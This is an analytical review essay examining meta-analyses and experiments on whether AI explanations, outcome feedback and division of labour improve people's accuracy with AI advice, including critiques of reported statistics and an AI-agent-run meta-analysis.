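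Two of the p-values in this analysis look wrong. In the unaided comparison, the p-value for studies with some concerns is 0.06 in the text but less than 0.001 in the table. The text is probably right, because the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.81. For the added effect in studies with some concerns, the p-value is 0.02 in both places, but the interval again includes zero and implies a p-value nearer 0.15, so Haag's description of that effect as significant is doubtful.

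Haag's criteria for low risk were also looser than the standard algorithm's. Haag rated a study low risk if its only weakness was the lack of an advance plan, reasoning that many fields rarely register such plans. Higgins and colleagues allow reviewers to override the algorithm if they give a reason, and note that reviewers can still look for selective reporting by comparing a paper's methods with its results. But researchers can pick their best analysis just as easily in fields where nobody registers plans, so even the 0.05 in the low-risk studies could be too high.

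Excluding the high-risk studies lowers the overall added effect from 0.09 to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is 0.7 percentage points if the standard deviation is 10 points. The result is no longer significant (p = 0.06), but the estimate barely changes. Both estimates are compatible with a benefit of about one point or almost none, and both are hard to reconcile with a large average benefit in experiments like these.

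### No explanation type stands out

Haag also estimated the added effect separately for each of the three explanation types. The paper counts in the table are from the 2026 comparison with AI-only support, and some papers tested more than one type.

| Explanation type | Papers | Added effect, 2026 (g) | Added effect, 2024 (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 19 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) |
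| Example-based | 7 | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) |
| Counterfactual, including anchors | 6 | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) |

Feature attribution is the only explanation type with a significant effect in the 2026 meta-analysis. That is not enough reason for designers to choose it, because a significant result for one type and a non-significant result for another do not show that the two differ. For this reason, Cochrane requires reviewers to test the difference between subgroups directly. Haag did so and found no significant difference (p = 0.49). Feature attribution has a narrow interval mainly because many more papers tested it. Going by the intervals, its advantage over examples is 0.04, with a range of about −0.18 to 0.26, so examples could well be the better choice.

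The changes in the estimates since Haag's 2024 version are another reason not to rank the explanation types. Feature attribution went from the smallest estimate to the largest, and the counterfactual estimate fell from 0.17 to just below zero.

That estimate is also hard to interpret because the counterfactual category includes anchors, such as the rules that Alufaisan and colleagues tested. If Haag used the 2022 figures for that study's reoffending task, a doubtful result about anchors lowers the average for counterfactuals.

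The types did differ significantly when compared with no support (p < 0.001), but Haag rightly gives this little weight. The only paper with example-based explanations in that comparison was the one on the fat content of meals, where the AI's advice alone raised accuracy by more than 20 points, so the apparent effect of explanation type is largely due to that one task.

Experiments that test several types of explanation on the same task give fairer comparisons, but their results differ. According to Haag's summaries, examples worked best when Humer and colleagues asked people to identify edible mushrooms, and Nguyen and colleagues found examples more effective than feature attributions for photographs of animals and objects. Wang and Yin, however, found that explanations showing which features mattered were the most effective for predicting reoffending and forest cover.

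### Cognitive fit as a possible reason

Haag interprets the lack of a clear winner through cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain why studies comparing graphs with tables had reached conflicting results. According to the theory, people solve a problem better when the form of the information matches what the task requires, such as a graph for spotting a trend or a table for looking up an exact figure. When the form doesn't match, people have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort and causes mistakes.

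For AI advice, the theory implies that the same type of explanation can help in one task and hinder in another. For example, photographs of similar mushrooms may suit a task people do by eye, while a list of weighted factors may suit a loan decision. Haag cites an experiment by Herm on medical images, in which explanations of why the AI gave its answer were associated with less mental effort and better performance than more complex explanations. In an investment task by Bauer and colleagues, explanations of the same general kind changed how people weighed the information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

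This reading is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task, so the data cannot show whether better-suited explanations had larger effects. Without such ratings, almost any result can be made consistent with the theory, because one can judge an explanation's fit by whether it helped. Haag's analysis of the outliers also gives some reason to doubt the theory. If the results hardly vary once five estimates are removed, there is little variation among the other 63 for differences in fit to explain.

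In a proper test, people would rate the fit of each explanation before seeing any results, and researchers would then check whether the ratings predict the effects. An experiment could go further by testing the same two explanation types on two different tasks, after researchers predict which type will work better on each.

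## Explanations in meta-analyses of people working with AI

Haag's meta-analysis estimated what explanations add to an AI's advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone wrote two larger meta-analyses on when people and AI do better together than apart, and treated explanation as one of several features that might make a difference. In 2024 they found no sign that explanations mattered, but in 2026, with an almost entirely new set of experiments, they found that people gained more from AI when they received explanations.

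### Augmentation and synergy

Both meta-analyses judge people with AI by two standards. If H is the average performance of people alone, A that of the AI alone and C that of people with AI, then

Augmentation: C > H

Synergy: C > max(H, A)

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly alone and 85% with help from an AI that gets 90% right by itself. The AI has augmented the doctor, but there is no synergy, because the hospital would make fewer mistakes by using the AI alone. Augmentation is still the more useful standard where law or safety requires a person to decide.

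For the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured H, A and C. They found 74 papers among 5,126 search results. Their rules were broader than Haag's: they accepted any numerical measure of performance, such as text quality or time taken, and kept experiments in which the same people worked both with and without AI. They did not require a group that received AI support without explanations, so an experiment could qualify without testing what its explanations added.

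Across 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, people with AI outperformed people alone (augmentation) by 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (synergy) by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). Results varied so much that these averages are a poor guide to any particular system. The published values of τ² give prediction intervals of about −0.6 to 1.9 for augmentation and −2.4 to 1.9 for synergy.

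To look for causes of this variation, Vaccaro and colleagues tested a dozen moderators, one at a time. Three of them matter most here:

| Experiments or conditions | Effect sizes | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| With an explanation | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
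| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |

Explanations made no significant difference to either outcome, and both estimates were slightly lower with explanations than without. The coding recorded only whether participants received an explanation of the AI's output. Highlighted words, similar cases and written rules all counted as explanations, so the effects of a type that helps and a type that misleads could cancel out.

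The supplement gives p = 0.212 for the synergy estimate with explanations, but the estimate's interval excludes zero, so either the p-value or the interval is wrong. This doesn't affect the main result, which depends on the difference between the two rows.

Synergy did vary with the type of task (p = 0.006). When people chose between options or gave a number, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average, though the confidence interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

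### Who is better alone

The results in the table differ most by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where the AI was better, people with AI scored 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI, so they closed a little over half of the gap. Where people were better, adding the AI raised their performance by about 0.4 and produced synergy.

Chance is unlikely to explain that synergy. If an unaided group scores unusually well by chance, the experiment is more likely to count as one where people were better than the AI, but the group with AI also looks worse by comparison, which would lower the 0.46. Chance could, however, explain some of the difference in augmentation, because an unaided group that scores badly by chance makes the AI look both better than people and helpful to them.

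More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%.

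Those figures come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), and the details of its experiments make the illustration less convincing. The researchers recruited 225 crowdworkers, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions, and each person judged 30 items. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, with 19 of 20 ordinary items correct but only three of ten items from two difficult groups. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. A third of participants worked unaided, a third saw only the AI's answers, and a third saw those answers plus a "behaviour description" on the difficult items, such as a note that the AI was right only 20% of the time on items of that kind.

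The combined scores of 90% and 69% match those of the groups that saw these descriptions, which scored about 8 and 14 points above unaided people. Seeing only the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy on either task. In one of the difficult bird groups, the AI kept confusing two species of woodpecker that unaided people could tell apart, and people who saw only its answers did significantly worse than unaided people. Those who also read that the AI often confused the two species avoided this drop in accuracy. So even where people were better than the AI, they needed to be told where it failed in order to know when to overrule it.

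The third task, classifying satellite images, doesn't fit the proposal well either. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, yet neither form of support significantly changed their accuracy. With 25 people per group, the study could have missed a modest gain, but their accuracy also had little room to improve.

The hotel review task shows that people can fail to use even plain information about an AI's errors. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on both groups of difficult reviews would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants who were given descriptions averaged 69%, and they were not significantly more accurate on the difficult reviews than the other groups of participants.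 Cabrera and colleagues think that participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it.

Behaviour descriptions tell people how often an AI errs on a kind of case, not why it gave a particular answer, so they are not explanations in the usual sense. But the bird experiment suggests that extra information can help when people have the skill to act on it. If the same is true of explanations, their effect depends on how skilled people are relative to the AI, and an average over all tasks could hide it.

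Synergy is also a questionable goal for designers. If the bird AI improved from 73% to 97% and people using it reached 94%, the synergy would disappear, but they would make fewer mistakes than before.

### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly involved older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) study generative AI, which produces text or images. They built a pipeline of AI agents that searches for papers, extracts the numbers and updates the results as new experiments appear.

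The pipeline started in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. It followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, which expanded the pool to 15,495 records. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 records. Another read the full papers, accepted 420 and recorded 1,955 effect sizes. Papers had to be peer-reviewed and report performance both for people alone and for people with generative AI. They did not have to test the AI alone, and only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include a comparison with the AI alone.

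| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Difference with explanations | Not significant | More augmentation (p = 0.002) |

The overall averages are similar. On average, people still did better with AI than without it, but still worse than the better of the two alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues also report a new result, that augmentation was greater when the AI provided an explanation. They don't report a corresponding difference in synergy.

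The p-value they give in their text doesn't show how large this difference was, but we can estimate a rough lower limit from the overall interval, which implies a standard error of 0.04. If the effect sizes came from separate experiments and half of them involved explanations, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 0.08. A p-value of 0.002 would then require a difference of about 0.25, and an uneven split would require a larger one. That is above the top of Haag's interval for the added effect of explanations (0.16). Either generative AI gives much more useful explanations, or something other than the explanations contributes to the difference.

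### How far the agents' work can be trusted

Vaccaro and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT models to screen abstracts, review full papers and extract data, then checked 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check, since the samples were small and they did the checking themselves. They also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audit separate random samples of 30 papers per stage.

| Stage | What the auditing agent found |
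|---|---|
| Screening | Agreed with 90% of decisions, and the rest were borderline |
| Full review | Agreed with 83%, and could not open the full paper in the other cases |
| Extraction | No incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size |

*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* describes earlier tests in which AI tools left out outcomes or invented numbers when extracting data. The audit found no such errors in a sample of 30 papers, which is a good result, but the AI tools could still make mistakes in up to about 10% of all papers. Two AI models may also misread the same passage in the same way.

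The more serious gap for the finding on explanations is that the audit results cover the numbers but not the moderators. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report how often the agents correctly coded whether an experiment included an explanation, and they list errors in moderator coding among the things larger audits should measure. They also don't define what counted as an explanation. With an image classifier, it's usually clear whether participants saw one. But a chatbot often gives reasons without being asked, so an agent has to decide whether an ordinary reply with some reasoning counts.

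Random coding errors would probably not create a false difference, because they mix the two groups and make them look more alike. Systematic errors could create one if, for example, an agent recorded an explanation more often when a paper described its system at length, and such papers also tended to test better systems.

### Comparing studies instead of groups

Even if every experiment were coded correctly, both meta-analyses would be comparing experiments that showed explanations with experiments that didn't. These experiments can also differ in their tasks, AI systems and pay, any of which could account for a difference in results. Randomly assigning participants within one experiment to see an explanation or not avoids this problem, because both groups do the same task with the same AI for the same pay. If their results differ by more than chance allows, the explanation caused the difference.

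Suppose that one experiment on hotel reviews finds an augmentation of 0.40 when people get AI support without an explanation and 0.45 when they get it with one. Another experiment, on photographs of meals, tests only support with an explanation and finds 1.10, because the AI is far better than people at that task. The average is 0.78 with explanations and 0.40 without, so explanations appear to add 0.38, although they added 0.05 in the only experiment that tested both.

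The regressions in the two meta-analyses mix both kinds of comparison. In the notation of the three-level model, the analysis of explanations is

gᵢⱼ = μ + βxᵢⱼ + uⱼ + wᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if people in comparison i of experiment j saw an explanation, and 0 if they did not. The coefficient β draws partly on differences within experiments and partly on differences between them. Analysts can separate the two by replacing βxᵢⱼ with

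β_W(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + β_B x̄ⱼ

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of experiment j's results that involve explanations. Only experiments that tested people both with and without explanations affect β_W, which is close to what Haag estimated. β_B captures differences between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues report a single estimate combining the two in both meta-analyses, but the 2024 data are public, so anyone could try to separate them.

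The combined estimate from 2024 is also imprecise. If the averages with and without explanations were independent, the difference in augmentation would be −0.03, with an interval from about −0.20 to 0.14. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower, because some experiments, such as the one by Bansal and colleagues, contributed results to both averages. Still, the 2024 result doesn't contradict the small benefit that Haag found. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it is compatible with explanations lowering people's accuracy by 2 points or raising it by more than 1.

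A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper described how such an analysis could be useful. Researchers would first look for features that go together with good results, then isolate those features in experiments to test whether they cause the results. Many such experiments on explanations already exist, and Haag's meta-analysis pools them. Their average should carry more weight than either of these two comparisons, at least for the older kinds of AI in Haag's sample.

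### Why the two results differ

The simplest reason for the change between 2024 and 2026 would be that explanations have improved. A language model can write its reasons in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to follow than a chart of weighted inputs. It can also add information that isn't in the case, such as a side effect the doctor had forgotten. The proof by Guo and colleagues that explanations can't help an ideal reasoner doesn't cover added information. However, explanations written by GPT-4o had no significant effect on accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, though it covered only two prediction tasks.

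The tasks have also changed. Nine in ten effect sizes in the 2024 data came from decision tasks, whereas four of the twelve reviews that supplied the first papers for *AutoAnalysis* were about education, and others covered programming, medicine and creative work. When a student asks a chatbot for help with an equation, the explanation may be most of the help. It covers the mathematics, not why the model produced its answer, so a finding that it improves performance would be weak evidence about explanations of a loan decision.

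The result for explanations could be due to chance, but this is not very likely. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of moderators they tested, and they ask readers to treat the differences as descriptive. A dozen moderators and two outcomes would require 24 tests. If no moderator had any real effect, at least one of those tests would give a p-value of 0.002 or lower about 5% of the time. A standard correction for 24 tests would set the significance threshold at about 0.002, so the result for explanations is borderline.

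Confounding seems a more serious concern, because other features of the experiments were also associated with greater augmentation. People gained more when the AI was better than they were (p = 0.007) and when they divided the work with it (p = 0.005), while crowdworkers gained less than other participants (p < 0.001). If experiments with explanations recruited more students and doctors and fewer crowdworkers, explanations would look helpful even if they did nothing. Smaller experiments also reported more augmentation in both datasets, so explanations could also look helpful for that reason alone if the experiments that tested them were smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these features overlap and that testing them one at a time cannot separate their effects.

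The 2026 result is therefore a good reason to run randomised experiments on explanations from current language models, but it is weak evidence that those explanations work. Confounding could equally have hidden a benefit in the 2024 result, if researchers tended to test explanations on tasks where AI advice helped less.

### Should researchers study explanations less?

After their 2024 results, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might "de-emphasize this line of inquiry", meaning work on explanations, confidence scores and types of participant. They recommended studying the relative skill of people and AI, the type of task and the division of labour instead.

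The best argument for this advice is that researchers have studied explanations far more than ways of dividing a task between people and AI. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 involved explanations, while only four, from three experiments, came from systems that assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In one of these experiments, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists corrected the information that an AI used to assess patients, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. These gains are much larger than the percentage point or so that explanations seem to add.

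Three experiments don't establish a general benefit, though. In the third, by Lai and colleagues, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote alone (5.5 compared with 5.8 out of 7). The average synergy with a division of labour was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In their advice, Vaccaro and colleagues call the division of labour a significant moderator, but in their results they list both it and explanation as not significant. Lack of significance therefore can't be the reason to stop studying explanation and study the division of labour instead. The reason to study the division of labour is that so few people have. The 2026 data support that choice, since the division of labour is associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031).

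The case against the advice is that explanations may still help in some settings even if their average effect is near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues expect features to interact, such as explanation and type of AI, but they had too few studies to detect this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with positive synergy where participants learned the correct answers and with negative synergy where they did not. This is also a comparison between studies, so it can't show cause, but a single average would hide such a pattern.

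Average performance may also be the wrong measure for some uses. Another referee for Nature Human Behaviour pointed out that people supervise AI in areas such as radiology and bail decisions mainly to catch rare but serious errors. An explanation that exposed one dangerous mistake in a thousand cases would be valuable to a hospital, but it would barely change the average in an experiment with 30 cases per person.

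On balance, the advice seems right about one common kind of experiment, in which researchers add a standard explanation to a classifier's output and check whether crowdworkers' average accuracy rises. Haag's pooled result already answers that question fairly well. The advice is less persuasive about experiments that test when explanations help, for instance by randomising explanations and also varying whether the AI is better or worse than the participants. Such an experiment would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that explanations add 0.2 standard deviations more in one setting than in another. That total is roughly 40% of the number of participants in the 23 papers that Haag pooled.

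## Outcome feedback and whether explanations help

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear difference in synergy between experiments with and without explanations. Berger and colleagues suspected that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the explanations. They recoded the same 74 papers for features that help people learn, especially outcome feedback (telling participants the correct answer after each case).

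The typical study had one session with a median of 30 cases and no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

### Averaging over many models

Berger and colleagues used robust Bayesian meta-regression, which fits many versions of a model and averages them. The versions differ on whether synergy differs at all between results with and without feedback, whether average synergy is zero, and whether publication bias has distorted the results. Each answer to each of these questions starts with a probability of 50%. Versions that predict the data well then gain probability and count for more in the average.

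The inclusion Bayes factor measures how far the data shift the odds that a feature such as feedback belongs in the model:

BF = [P(in | data) / P(out | data)] / [P(in) / P(out)]

Among results with explanations, the probability that synergy varies with feedback rose from 50% to 95.5%, which multiplies the odds by a factor of about 21 (0.955/0.045). A more sceptical reader who started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) could apply the same factor and would end up at about 70%. A factor near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a factor below 1 lowers them.

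The method also gives 95% credible intervals. If the starting assumptions are right, the true average has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

### Synergy with and without feedback

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI did worse together than the better of the two alone. When people received both, synergy (joint performance relative to the better of the two alone) was 0.60 higher (0 to 0.94), though the estimate of that group's synergy is uncertain enough to include zero. Without explanations, there was slight evidence that feedback made no difference (Bayes factor 0.59).

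True effects vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 among results with explanations. A new experiment would therefore have roughly a 65% chance of finding positive synergy if it gave people both explanations and feedback, and roughly a 35% chance if it gave them explanations alone.

Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. Berger and colleagues report 148 effect sizes with explanations alone and 24 with both explanations and feedback. These add up to 172, but the dataset has only 142 results with explanations, so 148 may be a misprint for 118. Their supplement lists 11 papers with feedback, not ten. These may only be reporting errors that don't affect the estimates, but the group with both is small by any count.

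### How feedback could make explanations useful

Berger and colleagues propose that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is. One way this could work is that people learn which explanations tend to accompany correct advice. Suppose an AI predicts whether used cars will pass their annual inspection and shows the main reason for each prediction:

| Car | AI's prediction | Main reason shown | Correct answer |
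|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | Worn brake discs | Fail |
| 2 | Fail | High mileage | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Recent service | Pass |
| 4 | Fail | High mileage | Pass |
| 5 | Fail | Worn brake discs | Fail |
| 6 | Fail | High mileage | Not yet known |

A participant who sees every column can notice that the AI has been wrong each time it cited mileage, and overrule it on car 6. Without explanations, the participant still knows that two of the AI's four "fail" predictions were wrong, but has to work out from the cars' details which ones to doubt. Without feedback, the participant never learns that the AI is unreliable when it cites mileage, and a plausible reason may make its wrong predictions more convincing.

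This is compatible with the proof by Guo and colleagues about ideal reasoners, who would already know that the AI overrates mileage. A real person might need the explanation to spot the pattern.

Feedback can't teach people to tell when the AI is wrong if it cites the same reasons for its errors as for its correct answers. People also need to see enough errors. An AI that is right 80% of the time makes about six errors in a typical 30-case study, and if these are spread over several kinds of reason, people see very few examples of each.

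### Did feedback cause the difference?

None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between experiments that also differ in other ways, as in the moderator analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. When Berger and colleagues added each of the original moderators to their model in turn, the direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 versions. This makes some simple confounders less likely, but the experiments also differ in ways that the original moderators don't cover.

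Only five papers gave people both explanations and feedback, and one of them, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), supplied three of the seven tasks. In it, Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose cases so that the AI would be about as accurate as people. This makes synergy easier to achieve, because neither is far ahead and each can correct some of the other's mistakes. On the two product-review tasks, they also paid bonuses for scoring above 90% and 95%, which nobody could earn by simply following the AI, because it was right 84% of the time.

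The same experiment shows that synergy did not depend on explanations. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw its advice and a confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw which words had most influenced the AI reached 88%. Everyone received feedback after each review. The two other tasks also produced synergy without explanations, and explanations made no significant difference on either.

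If people were learning which explanations to believe, explanations should at least have helped them catch the AI's errors. They did so in only one of the three tasks, book reviews, where people who saw the reasons for the AI's answer did about 5% better on the cases it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious enough for people to learn to rely on it less. On beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explanations made people worse at catching errors, even with feedback.

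Alufaisan and colleagues also randomised explanations while giving everyone feedback, and they found no significant benefit from explanations either.

The regressions also do not settle whether feedback matters more when people have explanations, because Berger and colleagues analysed results with and without explanations separately and never tested the difference directly. In their models, the interval for the difference between feedback and no feedback is roughly −0.18 to 0.49 without explanations, which overlaps with the interval of 0 to 0.94 with explanations. Among results with feedback, synergy was about 0.3 higher with explanations than without, but those intervals also overlap widely.

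The analysis may understate the value of feedback, because most papers report average performance over all cases, including the early ones, before participants had learned anything. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies. In those studies, people learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

### Experiments that varied both

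In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) randomised both feedback and explanations. They ran the same experiment with 800 people on one crowdwork platform and 711 on another. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They made estimates for 12 couples, two of them for practice, first on their own and then again after seeing the prediction of an AI that was about 79% accurate. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy.

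One group saw no explanation. Another saw a "global" explanation, a chart of the factors that most influence the AI's predictions overall. A third saw a "local" explanation, a chart of the factors behind the AI's prediction for that couple. After each revised estimate, half of each group also learned whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Feedback increased reliance (how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's) by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Feedback reduced their errors significantly in one experiment (by 0.16 standard deviations) but not in the other (0.05). Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced errors, and explanations did not work significantly better with feedback than without it.

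In the combined data, the extra reduction in error from having feedback and explanations together was 0.03 standard deviations of single estimates for global explanations (−0.07 to 0.12) and −0.02 for local ones (−0.11 to 0.08). Judging by the published intervals, people's average scores vary only about 0.4 times as much as single estimates. On a scale closer to Hedges' g, the extra benefit could therefore be at most about 0.3 for global explanations and 0.2 for local ones. The averages from Berger and colleagues imply an extra benefit of about 0.5, so the experiment is good evidence against an effect that large on this task, though a smaller one remains possible.

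It is a weaker test of the proposed mechanism. A global explanation is the same for every couple, so it can't help people tell which predictions to doubt. Local explanations can, but an AI with 79% accuracy would make only about two errors in ten scored cases, too few for anyone to learn reliably which of many factors to distrust.

Ahn and colleagues also found a possible reason why feedback improved accuracy less than it increased reliance. With feedback, people moved their estimates past the AI's in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without it, and away from the AI's in 7%, compared with 3%. After the AI's advice made an estimate worse, they tended to rely on it less for the next couple of estimates. But one bad outcome is weak evidence about an AI that is usually right, so some of these reactions made people less accurate.

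He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested a short tutorial and explanations on 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's advice. Half took the tutorial, which had four questions with the correct answers and the reasons any wrong choice was wrong. Half saw the phrases that had most influenced the AI. The explanations did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately. The tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. It helped people who had overestimated themselves use the AI's advice better, but those who had underestimated themselves did worse afterwards, possibly because they came to think they were better than the AI. Four questions are also too few to learn much about the AI's explanations.

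The evidence is stronger that feedback teaches people how reliable an AI is overall. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with language models instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. With feedback after each conversation, people came to accept a consistently right model's answers 67% of the time and a consistently wrong model's answers 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people could not tell from the arguments which model was right.

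One of these experiments also replaced the conversation with a bare hint, such as "The correct answer is: A". A good track record did not increase reliance significantly more when models gave arguments than when they gave bare hints. People seem to have learned from how often the advice was right, without needing reasons. But because each model was always right or always wrong, the explanations contained no pattern for people to learn. None of these experiments tested the mechanism directly by randomly assigning both feedback and local explanations over enough cases to include many errors.

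### When the correct answer comes late or never

Even if feedback does make explanations useful, many people who use AI advice don't get prompt feedback. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial or dietary advice can take a long time to appear. The outcome of a job application depends on so many things that a rejected applicant learns little about whether the advice was good. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

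Decisions can also prevent people from seeing the outcome. A bank learns whether the customers it lends to repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If its AI recommends rejecting good applicants because they have changed jobs often, loan officers who follow the advice will never see evidence that this is a bad reason.

An organisation could instead let staff practise on past cases with known outcomes. A radiology department, for example, could use old scans with diagnoses confirmed by later tests. This would take much longer than a short tutorial. If an AI is right 90% of the time and gives five kinds of reason, doctors would need about 500 cases to see ten errors for each kind. The department could shorten the training by including a higher share of the AI's errors, but it would have to tell doctors, or they would learn to distrust the AI too much. It might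 also have to repeat the training after a software update, because the new version could make different mistakes.

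## Reviews of saliency maps and medical AI that count results

Haag's meta-analysis contains little evidence about doctors. Several reviews cover medical AI, or image-reading tasks like those in medicine, but they count results instead of pooling them.

### How vote counting misleads

In vote counting, reviewers label each study as positive, null or negative and compare the totals. Suppose five studies test an AI that reads X-rays and explains its answers:

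| Study | Doctors | Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Explained support with no support | +9 | Positive |
| 2 | 10 | Explained support with no support | +7 | Positive |
| 3 | 12 | Explained support with no support | +8 | Positive |
| 4 | 100 | Explained support with AI-only support | +1 | Null |
| 5 | 120 | Explained support with AI-only support | 0 | Null |

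Three of the five studies are positive, but they included only 30 of the 250 doctors, and their gains may come entirely from the AI's advice. Only studies 4 and 5 separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, and their average gain, weighted by the number of doctors, is less than half a point. A reviewer who only counted positive results could still write that most studies found a benefit.

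Counting how many studies found a significant effect can also hide a real benefit, because small studies often miss it. If twenty studies with 50 people per group all tested an explanation that raises accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations, typically only three or four would find a significant difference.

McKenzie and Brennan note that reviewers often count votes without realising it when they write that "most studies found" something. They advise counting only one result per study, and they reject labels based on a reviewer's own mix of direction, size and significance.

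### Saliency maps

A saliency map, a form of feature attribution, marks the regions of an image that most influenced an AI's classification, often with a coloured overlay. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of these maps, 47 of which had a comparison condition without explanations. Of these, 26 (55%) reported a benefit, 33 (70%) no effect and 14 (30%) a negative effect.

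The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could count under several headings. A study in which maps helped overall but did harm in one condition counted equally as a benefit and a harm, so Müller warns against reading much into the totals. Some of the benefits and harms counted are probably due to chance. If maps had no effect, a study with six independent comparisons would still have about a 14% chance of finding at least one significant benefit, and the same chance of finding a harm. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, so some of the benefits may be differences that nobody tested statistically.

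The review gives more information about the tasks in which maps help. In just over half of the studies, the task was about the AI, such as predicting its answer or looking for flaws in how it worked. In 40%, the task was about the image, such as naming a bird or deciding whether a scan showed a tumour. The remaining studies had both kinds.

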